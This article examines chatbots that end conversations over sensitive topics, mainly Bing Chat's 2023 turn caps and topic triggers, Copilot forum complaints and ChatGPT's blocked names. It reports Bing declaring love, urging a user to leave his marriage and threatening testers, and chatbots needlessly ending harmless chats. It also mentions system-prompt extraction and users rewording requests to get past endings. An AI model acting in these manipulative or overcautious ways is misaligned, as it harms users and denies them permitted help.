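# Chatbots that end the conversation when a sensitive topic comes up

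## What it means for a chatbot to end a conversation over a topic

Most consumer chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. When a user asks for something the company behind the chatbot does not want it to provide, the chatbot usually refuses that request but leaves the conversation open. Some chatbots instead end the conversation, so the user has to start a new one.

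In February 2023, a Bloomberg reporter tested Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine. The reporter thanked it, got a friendly reply, and clicked on a follow-up question that Bing had suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". The reporter typed "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank responses, according to Futurism's account of Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023).

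gHacks' *Microsoft trying to make Bing Chat AI emotionless* describes the same question with the same result. Further messages met silence, and only the "new topic" button helped, because it reset the chat. Bing also declined to name a favourite film, but after that answer the conversation carried on. The film answer was a refusal. The answer about feelings was a forced ending: the system closes a conversation, so that the user can send nothing more in it. The button performed a reset, which clears the conversation's history and starts the user again with a model that has seen none of it. Forced endings and resets often come together, but a company can also close a thread and leave it readable, or clear the history and let the user go on typing.

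Companies have other reactions to choose from, some of them much milder.

| Reaction | What happens | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | The reply gives the safe part of what the user asked for and withholds the rest | The thread and most of the answer |
| Refusal | The model declines one request | The thread and its history |
| Fallback | A less capable model answers the blocked request in the same conversation | The thread, with a weaker answer |
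| Reset | The system clears the history | An empty chat |
| Forced ending | The system closes the conversation | Usually the right to open a new one |
| Account ban | The company shuts the user out | Nothing on that service |

In a graded response, the chatbot's reaction grows with the risk, from a caution or a partial answer up to ending the conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to give partial answers by a method it calls safe completion. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes this method as being as helpful as possible within safety limits. A tripwire, by contrast, is an automatic check that acts as soon as it detects a listed topic, whatever the user's purpose. From the outside, Bing's reaction to the word "feel" looks like a tripwire, since the user's purpose was to click a button that Bing had offered.

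### Four questions to ask of any such mechanism

Conversation endings that look alike on the screen can differ considerably in what triggers them, who decides on them, what the user loses, and what options remain.

The trigger may be a single word. When a Bloomberg reporter asked to call Microsoft's chatbot "Sydney", the company's internal name for it, the reply ended with "This conversation is over. Goodbye." The trigger may also be a whole topic, such as the chatbot's feelings, or a long run of messages that would not be enough individually. Signs of danger can be a trigger too. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when users seem to be planning to hurt others. A single word is the easiest trigger to build, but it is the least reliable sign of what the user wants. Waiting for a pattern of messages gives the system more evidence but lets several bad messages through first.

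It is harder to see who or what decides to end the conversation. The simplest method is a list of forbidden words. A company may also use a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts messages or replies into categories such as allowed and blocked. In the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's messages, the company can instruct the model to drop certain subjects. Some companies give the model a tool to end the conversation itself, which is called a model-initiated exit. A legal rule can also leave the company no choice.

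Several of these mechanisms usually work at once. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes classifiers that check both what the user types and what the model writes, along with a system prompt (the "metaprompt") that steers the model. It lists withholding the reply, moving the user to a different topic, and sending the user to ordinary web search as examples of what can follow a flag. A user who sees "I prefer not to continue" cannot tell whether a classifier triggered a stock sentence or the model wrote it under instruction. The difference matters to anyone who wants the behaviour changed, because a company can edit a word list in minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer.

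When a chatbot ends a conversation, the user may lose a single reply, the whole thread and its history, or their account. OpenAI's classifiers, for instance, block single replies, and its human reviewers can ban accounts. The loss also depends on what the user can do next. When Bing ended a chat, the user's only option was a button that wiped it. When Anthropic's model Claude ends an abusive conversation, users keep their work because they can edit an earlier message and branch off from there, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of* (2025).

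### Why a company might end a chat instead of refusing

A language model has no memory of a chat apart from the text it receives. Each time the user sends a message, the system gives the model a text called the context, which includes earlier messages. According to Microsoft, Bing Chat's context held the new message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. The conversation includes the model's own replies, so if those have taken on a strange tone or accepted a false premise, the model has to continue from them, and its later replies tend to have the same problem. Fortune (2023) reported that after Bing Chat repeatedly declared its love for one user, the user tried several times to change the subject, and each time the chatbot returned to love.

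In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for ordinary tasks, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the models got the same pieces together in a single message, they kept about 95% of their full score, so most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns. The models tended to guess an answer too early and then rely on the wrong guess. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to take the result to a new conversation.

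Those models date from 2025 and earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still lost between 14 and 22 points out of 100. The researchers then took the finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures, a net gain of 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or less than 6%. Results improved a lot on tasks that call software tools but got worse on coding tasks, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its own history.

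Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Li and colleagues checked for this in 40 selected conversations with one model and still found a clear gain. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports the same tendency in video models. Deleting earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, and wrong earlier replies made later answers less accurate.

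A company that considers closing chats is usually more concerned about harmful answers than wrong ones. The evidence on harmful answers is thinner, but it points the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against the safeguards many messages later. One hypothesis, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes from earlier research, is dilution, meaning that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model attends to as the chat grows.

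The subject of the conversation seems to matter too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual assistant pattern, and found large shifts in therapy-like chats and philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, but only slight shifts in coding and writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers 23 models in long coding sessions, reports substantial drift in some models and almost none in others. In those sessions, replacing the full history with a summary did not reliably remove the drift, but inserting a single anchor largely restored the intended manner. If that holds for other kinds of chat, companies have a less drastic remedy than wiping the conversation.

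Microsoft set a blunt limit of five exchanges per Bing Chat session. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model".

Another reason to end the conversation is that a refusal lets the user reword the request and try again, and each attempt adds text that may influence the next reply. Repeating the refusal does not solve this. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that a chatbot that gives the same refusal word for word reaches a dead end, where the user either escalates or leaves. The paper argues for repair rather than closing the chat sooner. It says the chatbot should acknowledge the user's point of view and offer a next step, so that the conversation can recover after the refusal.

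None of these reasons applies to the Bloomberg reporter's chat, which consisted of a thank-you and a suggested question. Nothing had gone wrong, so there was no bad history to remove. Ending a conversation at the first mention of a topic can only be a precaution against what might follow. A precaution needs a different justification, which depends on how often the feared outcome would have happened.

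### What a reset throws away

A reset removes the harmless part of a thread along with the rest. If a user spends an hour on a draft and then writes one sentence that triggers a check, the reset deletes the draft's whole history, including the corrections, the agreed outline, and the facts the user typed in. The experiments by Li and colleagues were less drastic, removing only the model's replies and keeping the user's messages.

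Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, measured the effect of a full restart. In their main test, a model playing Twenty Questions misread an answer and later made a wrong guess. When it restarted from scratch, remembering only that this guess was wrong, it needed on average 41.8 further exchanges to find the right answer. With a method that estimates which earlier answer the model misread and repairs only that, it needed 8.1. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and also played the user, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

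Restarting did better in a second test from the same paper, where the user had a few fixed requirements, such as a cheap hotel in the east of town. A restart took 3.2 exchanges, which was more than the 2.6 for selective repair but fewer than any of the simpler repair methods, probably because each requirement takes only one sentence to restate. The effort a reset requires therefore depends on how much the user would have to rebuild, which is little for someone looking for a hotel and a great deal for someone forty messages into a manuscript. A check based only on the latest message doesn't account for that difference.

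A reset can also remove evidence of danger. If a user speaks of suicide in one chat and then opens another, a model that has no access to the first may treat a worrying request in the second as routine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. For users with such notes, a new chat in ChatGPT is therefore no longer a complete reset.

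### How often a stop is wrong

Any check will flag some harmless messages as harmful (false positives). Because harmful messages are rare, even an accurate check can stop far more harmless messages than harmful ones.

*Illustration, with invented figures.* Take a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful messages. It also stops 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. The share of its stops that are right is

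95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The check is correct on 99.9% of messages, but ten out of eleven people it stops have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a medical comparison: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is not extreme. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures measure signs of distress rather than harmful requests, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially. At 0.05%, about 32% of the stops made by the check in the illustration would be correct. At 0.01%, for half of its stops to be correct, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless messages.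 A company can reach that rate by making the check less sensitive, but the check then misses more of the 100 messages it is meant to catch.

Whether 9% is tolerable depends on how the chatbot reacts. A thousand mistaken reactions are a small nuisance if each is a partial answer or an added line with a helpline number, but if each is a forced ending, a thousand people lose their conversations. The same classifier can be accurate enough to trigger the milder reactions and much too crude to end conversations, which is the main argument for a graded response.

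The error rate also looks different from inside a conversation, because the check runs again on every message.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it wrongly ends a harmless 20-message chat is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. For a 40-message chat, the chance is about 18%.

Users also lose more to wrongful stops in longer chats. If every stop wipes the thread, a user who plans a 20-message chat will lose an average of 0.9 earlier messages to wrongful stops, while a user who plans a 40-message chat will lose an average of 3.4, nearly four times as many.

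The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. A check that wrongly flags one question about viruses will probably flag the next one too, while a conversation about recipes may never be flagged. At the same average error rate, fewer than 9.5% of conversations would therefore be wrongly ended, but this would happen repeatedly to the same people, those whose ordinary work or study is close to a listed topic.

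## Microsoft's Zo and Bing Chat, 2016 to 2023

Microsoft was ending chats over sensitive topics well before Bing Chat, starting with Zo, a chatbot it built after an earlier one, Tay, failed publicly. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and let it learn from the messages it received. Trolls flooded it with slurs and slogans, Tay repeated them, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, as Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* recounts.

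Zo appeared nine months later on the messaging app Kik, with the persona of a teenage girl. At first it only deflected sensitive topics and kept the conversation open. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* describes a chat in which Zo refused to discuss politics four times. When asked what it would rather discuss, it suggested who invented the first pickle.

By 2018, a Quartz writer who had been checking in on Zo for over a year had found that any mention of Jews, Arabs, Muslims, the Middle East or a well-known American politician triggered a stock reply, whatever else the message contained. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and a question about what had happened, but when the writer added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also brushed off a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah"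 but gave a friendly reply to "We have church on Sunday". If the user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation, in one case with the words "like im better than u bye". Quartz did not report how long Zo stayed away or whether a new message brought it back, so this may not have been a forced ending in the strict sense.

The filter also missed sensitive subjects that Zo brought up itself, because it looked for forbidden words in the user's messages. In its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, Zo answered a question about healthcare by saying that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had taken action against them.

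Microsoft told Quartz that it was using "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation. After Quartz asked about particular cases, Zo began trying to change the subject when a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", but it still eventually left the conversation. Other developers had found a way to prevent a second Tay without banning topics. Lauren Kunze, the head of the chatbot platform Pandorabots, told Quartz that its bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything a user taught them before it reached other users. This addresses Tay's actual weakness, which was that strangers could teach it what to say to everyone else, and still lets the girl who mentions her bar mitzvah go on talking.

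### The hostile chats of February 2023 and the five-turn cap

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, and more than a million people tried it within two weeks, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*. Microsoft said that most of them responded positively, but others ended up arguing with the chatbot. Fortune (2023) printed an exchange in which Bing accused a user of wasting its time, then suggested that the user apologize, change the subject, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Bloomberg noted that Bing had compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, describes how Bing told him it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage. Roose added that Bing had threatened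 other testers for trying to violate its rules.

In mid-February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft said this happened because long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes takes on the user's tone. The company later called the result "conversational drift". It said the change of tone took a lot of prompting, so most users would never see it.

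The two causes call for different remedies. Microsoft said it might add a tool to give the model a fresh start when it had lost track of the question. Control over tone could address the model's copying of the user's tone, and Microsoft soon announced a test in which users could choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. But it first took a simpler step. On 17 February it limited every conversation to five turns (one question and one reply each) and every user to 50 turns a day. At the end of a session, the user had to clear the context by clicking on a picture of a broom.

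When Microsoft announced the cap, it said that the "vast majority" of users found the answer they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in judging the cap's effect, because even if a turn counts as two messages, a 50-message conversation has 25 turns, five times the new limit. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that went past five turns, which is needed to judge how many the cap would cut short.

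The limit was also only a third of the 15-question length at which Microsoft said it had seen trouble. A cap of 12 turns would also have prevented sessions that long. Microsoft may have wanted a safety margin or seen problems start earlier in some chats, but it gave neither reason in its announcement.

The daily limit is harder to explain by drift. Each session started with an empty context, so the model should have been no more likely to drift in a user's eleventh session of the day than in the first. gHacks took the daily limit as a sign that the length of individual chats was not the whole problem. Microsoft may have wanted to limit how long anyone could spend provoking the chatbot, although it did not say so.

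The cap hardly mattered to users with simple questions, but someone planning a long trip or working through a text had to explain the task again after every fifth reply. Users also couldn't go back to earlier chats. On 25 April, Neowin's *Bing Chat rolls out another big disengagement rate improvement update* (2023) still listed saved chat histories among the features that Microsoft had promised more than once and not delivered.

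### The topics that ended a chat

Microsoft announced "one notable change" on 17 February, but users found another. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists three new restrictions from that Friday: a daily limit, a session limit, and a ban on discussing Bing's AI itself. A few days later, Windows Latest (2023) reported from its own tests that Bing had also lost harmless abilities such as creating questionnaires.

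Bloomberg's test shows that the topic ban worked independently of the cap on turns. In one session, the reporter clicked on Bing's own suggested question about how it felt to be a search engine, and the chat ended on its second turn. Microsoft had raised the limit to six the day before. In her other attempt, the reporter asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney. She explained in the same message that she knew it was Bing and that the name was only pretend, but Bing replied that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and said goodbye.

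O'Brien reported on the same day that Bing responded to technical questions about how it worked, or about the rules that guided it, with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". A week earlier, it would have answered them. Also on 22 February, DaleRoss (2023) complained in *Conversation Stoppers*, on a Microsoft forum, that asking "Can you explain the new Bing Chat feature?" had ended the conversation and used up one of the session's turns. DaleRoss already knew the answer and had wanted to make a video showing other people how useful Bing Chat was.

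| | Turn cap | Topic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | The number of exchanges | A mention of Bing's feelings, rules, workings or code name |
| Earliest point | After the fifth turn | Any turn |
| Did Microsoft announce it? | Yes, with reasons | Not in its post of 17 February |
| Could the user see it coming? | Yes, after Microsoft added a counter | No |

The forbidden topics had all come up in the embarrassing conversations of the previous two weeks, in which Bing revealed its code name, argued about its rules and declared its love. Quartz had noticed five years earlier that nearly all the subjects Zo refused to discuss similarly corresponded to the trolling that had overwhelmed Tay. In both cases Microsoft seems to have based the list on the last scandal. This is quick and prevents an exact repeat, but it selects topics for how bad they looked in the press rather than for how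 often they lead to harm.

Ending conversations over sensitive topics also affects people who are simply curious about a new product. First-time users would naturally ask how Bing worked, and Microsoft encouraged such questions. The April 2023 version of its paper on responsible AI describes ready-made suggestions meant to inform users about the system, such as "How does Bing use AI?" and "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?" In February of that year, Bing ended conversations with users who asked in their own words how it worked.

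When Bloomberg asked about Bing Chat ending conversations, a Microsoft spokesperson did not explain what triggered the endings. The spokesperson said the company had updated the service several times and would keep tuning its "techniques and limits" during the preview.

### How the endings worked

The turn cap only counted turns, so it applied in the same way to a quarrel and a request for a recipe. This made it crude but predictable. Users could not easily tell when a session was about to end, so Microsoft added a display of turns at the end of February.

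Microsoft has never published an equally clear account of the topic trigger. There are two candidates, and they may have worked together.

One possible explanation is a classifier, which would explain why so many users got the identical apologetic sentence. Microsoft's paper doesn't include closing the conversation in its examples of what might follow a classifier's flag, but the list is not meant to be complete.

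The other candidate is the system prompt. The best public evidence for it comes from Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services and posted updates on Twitter about Bing's progress. On 5 April 2023 Parakhin announced version 98 of the prompt, which would arrive in two stages, according to Neowin (2023). The first would make Bing less likely to refuse to create things such as computer code, and the second would reduce "disengagements", the team's word for ending a chat. If changing the prompt can reduce disengagements, the prompt must have caused at least some of them. The second stage could have included other changes too, so it is unclear from the announcement how many the prompt caused.

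An earlier message from Parakhin also supports this. In the message, quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, Parakhin said that version 96 of the prompt would relax some constraints, and that Microsoft needed this version in place before it could raise the number of turns. Parakhin did not say which constraints.

People have looked to leaked prompts for an explanation. In Bing's first days, users got it to print what appeared to be its instructions, including one not to disclose the name Sydney. That would account for a refusal to discuss the name, but not for ending the conversation. A more explicit prompt, leaked in May 2023, belonged to GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. It told the model to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and to stop replying and end the conversation when it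 disagreed with the user. This is good evidence that someone in the same corporate group wrote a system prompt telling a model to end conversations, but weaker evidence about Bing. A model reciting its own instructions may also omit or invent parts of them.

Bloomberg and gHacks got no reply after Bing ended a conversation. A language model normally writes something when it receives a message, so the lack of a reply suggests that software outside the model had closed the session, perhaps on a signal from the model or from a classifier. If the signal came from the model, Bing's endings resembled the later model-initiated exit, except that Microsoft's instructions apparently covered whole subjects and not only abuse.

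### The retreat from the caps

The five-turn limit lasted four days. On 21 February Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* attributed it to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model, and said many users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft raised the limits slightly and promised to increase the daily limit to 100 turns, after which ordinary searches would no longer count towards it. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, on the technology site Windows Central, reported a backlash on social media against the original restrictions.

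Microsoft raised the limit further every week or two, announcing most of the increases in short messages on Twitter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports the increase to eight, which Parakhin confirmed on 4 March. A few days later the limit dropped back to six by mistake, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* quotes Parakhin's apology for the "regression". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, justified the increase to ten by saying that engineers were "making steady progress with quality of experience", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reports that users noticed at the end of the month that the session limit had doubled, and that a Microsoft executive confirmed it. The June edition of Microsoft's *Bing Preview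 Release Notes* records the last big increase.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Neowin |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| June | 30 | 300 | Microsoft |

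By the end of March, Microsoft was allowing sessions longer than the 15 questions at which it had first identified problems, and by June it was allowing 30. Either something other than the cap was keeping the chats acceptable by then, or Microsoft had decided to tolerate the remaining drift. Mehdi's remark about quality favours the first explanation. Over the same weeks, the company had also changed the prompt and let users choose a tone, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible.

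By the time of the June notes, Bing had a chat history, and the higher limit applied to the conversations in it. Users could return to a conversation that had hit the old limit and continue where they had stopped. Microsoft had by then found a way to limit a conversation's length without erasing it, although its February announcement had said that the context "needs to be cleared".

In September Parakhin wrote that nobody reached 30 turns, and that the cap was mostly a way to slow down automated programs and remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). Parakhin added that software could detect a change of subject and do this automatically, but that it would take an extra call to a model and make Bing slower. This suggests that companies use blunt limits partly because counting turns takes almost no time or computing power, whereas checking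 what a conversation is about takes some of both on every message.

### Fewer needless endings

Microsoft took longer to loosen the topic trigger. In April 2023, two months after Bloomberg's test, it added an item called "Reducing End-of-conversation Triggers" to its *Bing Preview Release Notes*. Microsoft acknowledged there that messages would sometimes cause Bing to "unnecessarily end conversations", and gave two of the stock sentences as examples, the one about preferring not to continue and "It might be time to move on to a new topic". It said this should now happen less often and that the team was still investigating.

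On 25 April Parakhin announced another improvement, which cut "the most egregious category by more than 3x", and posted a chart. According to a follow-up message, this category was cases in which Bing said it could not continue "without obvious reason". Search Engine Roundtable (2023) asked Parakhin which category the chart showed and got no answer. Endicott's *Bing Chat will now make sure to give content creators credit* reproduces the following week's release notes, which mention further changes to some of the worst cases.

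A threefold reduction is a large improvement, but its overall effect is unclear because Parakhin gave neither the starting rate nor the share of needless endings that fell into this category. If, hypothetically, the category made up 30% of all needless endings, cutting it to a third would reduce the total by 20%. If it made up 90%, the total would fall by 60%. The number of users affected also depends on whether Bing had been ending one harmless chat in 20 or one in 2,000.

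Still, the episode is unusual because Microsoft admitted publicly, more than once, that its chatbot was ending conversations for no good reason. The company also tracked these endings closely enough to chart them. It must have had some way to tell needless endings from justified ones, and presumably could have published the rates.

### What users made of the endings

Some of the first complaints were about Bing's personality. Fans of the earlier, more emotional version said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, a word Futurism repeated from an Ars Technica headline. The more practical and lasting complaint was that users could not tell what they had done wrong.

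Complaints continued after Microsoft renamed Bing Chat Copilot. In June 2024, Real_Name_Here (2024) started a long thread on a Microsoft forum, *Why does Copilot stop answering?*, writing that Copilot often demanded a change of topic for reasons that seemed "entirely random", and did so again when asked the same question in a new chat. Other users described what they had been asking about when this happened. One had asked whether Copilot could process more than text, and another whether it could imitate human emotion. A third was studying civics for a high-school diploma. Several had asked about the American presidential election, including one who wanted to know what percentage of Democratic office-holders had endorsed Kamala Harris.

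These accounts come from people annoyed enough to post on a forum, so they don't show how often Copilot closed a harmless chat. They do suggest what people conclude when a chatbot stops without giving a reason. One user decided that Microsoft was favouring Harris. Another thought that Copilot became annoyed when someone contradicted it, and the person who started the thread had concluded that it was chance. A general rule against discussing elections would explain the political cases quite well, but nobody in the thread could confirm it. One participant, Chris_Ferraro, had been to a meeting where Microsoft would not share details of its safeguards, which were blocking some useful work-related searches. Ferraro thought the reasons for this secrecy were obvious, since anyone who knows exactly what triggers a check can avoid triggering it.

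Users still found ways around the endings. Some got an answer by starting again and explaining why they were asking, others by being conciliatory, and others by showing a new chat what had happened in the old one. The civics student reported that Copilot helped readily once told about the course. The user who asked about endorsements restarted, demanded to know who was responsible for withholding public data, and received an apology and a figure of 72%. When the user then asked for the names of those who had not yet endorsed Harris, the chatbot again told the user to change the topic.

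If these reports are accurate, the endings were inconsistent in a way that undermined their purpose. Users could get past some of them by giving a reason, true or not. People who tried again did better than those who gave up at the first ending, but there is no reason to think they had better intentions. Several frustrated users left. One said they would stay with ChatGPT, and the one who had asked about endorsements had moved to another service.

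Another participant, Bortain, suggested a milder design in which Copilot would say it was unable to answer but leave the topic open for other questions. This would be a refusal, which Bing had been able to give from the start.

### Copilot since 2024

The turn limit remained after Bing Chat was renamed Copilot. In February 2024, a user reported on Microsoft's support site that Copilot kept thanking them for the conversation, saying it had reached its limit, and asking them to press "New topic" (*Copilot wont change topic*, 2024). The user pressed it each time but got the same message again.

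The most recent reports are from January 2026. In *I was doing a route planning for GPX in Copilot*, Adamson (2026) describes using Copilot to prepare a file for a navigation device. Copilot offered to produce a downloadable file, Adamson accepted, and Copilot then replied that it could not chat about that topic. Adamson asked several times which topic it meant, got the same reply, and could not continue. Nothing in the request seems dangerous. The only response on the support site came from another AI system, which suggested that the request might have been out of scope or that Copilot might have reached some limitation, and recommended rephrasing.

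Microsoft's business version also has a length limit. *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (Zhamatix, 2024) calls the message in its title incredibly annoying. In a reply from 12 January 2026, a user describes a search through six months of email that Copilot cut off just as it was getting to the relevant messages, and the user had to start over. The same user had run into similar limits in ChatGPT and Claude. These endings may reflect how much text the system can handle in one conversation, and they have nothing to do with sensitive topics.

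Copilot was therefore still ending some conversations in early 2026, in one case apparently because of the topic. A few forum posts can't show how common this was or whether it continued later in the year.

### What the endings achieved

The turn cap was defensible as an emergency measure for a few weeks, even if a limit of five was needlessly low. Microsoft had found that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and the cap made such sessions impossible. It also took effect immediately, while retraining a model or rewriting its instructions takes time and may fail.

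The effect of the topic trigger is much harder to judge. It presumably prevented some strange replies about Bing's feelings, but most of the conversations it ended would probably have been harmless, because people asked about Bing out of curiosity and chats were already limited to five turns. With that limit in place, the trigger could only prevent harm to users in the first few turns. Microsoft has not published an estimate of that harm.

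Microsoft's paper describes a system for measuring harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a program played the user and held those conversations with Bing. GPT-4, the OpenAI model on which Bing ran, then labelled the results using guidelines adapted from those human experts use. The team refined the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with people's, and used the labels to calculate how well Bing was limiting harmful content. It updated these measurements each time it changed the product or proposed a new safeguard. Microsoft could have used this system to test directly the effect of ending conversations on sensitive topics, by running the same simulated conversations with the topic trigger on, with it off, and with a plain refusal in its place. The paper reports no such comparison and gives no rates of harmful content.

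Microsoft said that its internal testing would not typically have found the long, intricate sessions that caused the trouble in February, so a test with simulated users might have underestimated what the trigger prevented. It would still have provided some evidence. The figures Microsoft did publish cover other things: 71% of ratings for Bing's answers in the first week were positive, about 1% of chats were very long, and one category of needless endings fell by more than two-thirds.

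A less charitable view is that the endings were meant to limit bad press. gHacks thought this was clearly Microsoft's aim, and that the company was arguably overreacting. Futurism pointed out that a search tool that talks about harming people is bad for business, and that the new restrictions did nothing about Bing's more ordinary problem of inaccurate answers. Bing did not close a chat because it had given the user a wrong figure from a financial report. On this view the trigger was quite successful, because a chat that closes when feelings come up is much less newsworthy than one in which the chatbot declares its love.

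Protecting a company's reputation can be legitimate, though it is not the same as protecting its users, and some of the February replies were unpleasant for the people who received them. But a refusal might have served both purposes. A refusal was enough for gHacks' question about a favourite film, which was at least as personal as the one about being a search engine. Microsoft has published nothing to indicate that the question about feelings needed a stronger response.

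## The names that stopped ChatGPT's replies, 2024

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" could stop a reply, a much narrower trigger than the whole subjects over which Bing ended chats. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when people asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT began an answer, stopped partway, deleted the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response."

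404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the name ended the chat even when it came up in the middle of a conversation, and *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) adds that people had to open a new chat to continue. A user could trigger this forced ending by asking for help with a class list that included the name.

Users on Reddit and other sites tried more names and found five that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. There may have been others they didn't try. OpenAI later told Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that it treated a "tiny number" of names this way. The Atlantic published Zittrain's article about this on 17 December, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils* (2025) reprints it.

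OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of replies. By Tuesday, 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. The other five names still caused the error when the business magazine Entrepreneur tried them. A New York Times report, which Deccan Herald ran a few days later as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, says four of them still caused the error, all except Scorza.

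### How a check on the output stops a reply halfway

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, and ChatGPT displays them as they arrive. A separate program can read the same text as it grows. What users and reporters saw fits a simple sequence:

1. The model produces the next piece of the reply, and the app adds it to the screen.
2. The filter compares the text so far with a list of names.
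3. If the text contains none of them, the model carries on.
4. If the latest piece completes a listed name, the filter stops the reply, and the app replaces the text with an error message.
5. The app closes the conversation.

In one of Zittrain's attempts, the reply stopped just before the name, and in the next it stopped a couple of syllables into it. Both can happen if the filter and the display run at slightly different speeds. OpenAI could have avoided half-finished replies by checking each one before showing any of it. Zittrain mentions a common guess that it chose not to because everyone would then have to wait for a check that hardly any reply needs.

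There is good evidence that the filter was separate from the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use the same models. Zittrain found that ChatGPT also worked normally when its reply used a slight variation of the name, or a stand-in word, instead of the exact name. In a case described by 404 Media, the request contained the name only in scrambled form, but ChatGPT stopped when it tried to write the name correctly.

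404 Media found that a listed name anywhere in the user's message would end the chat. It is less clear whether the filter checked users' messages as well as ChatGPT's replies, since ChatGPT often repeats names from a message and may have triggered the filter that way.

### One name, many people

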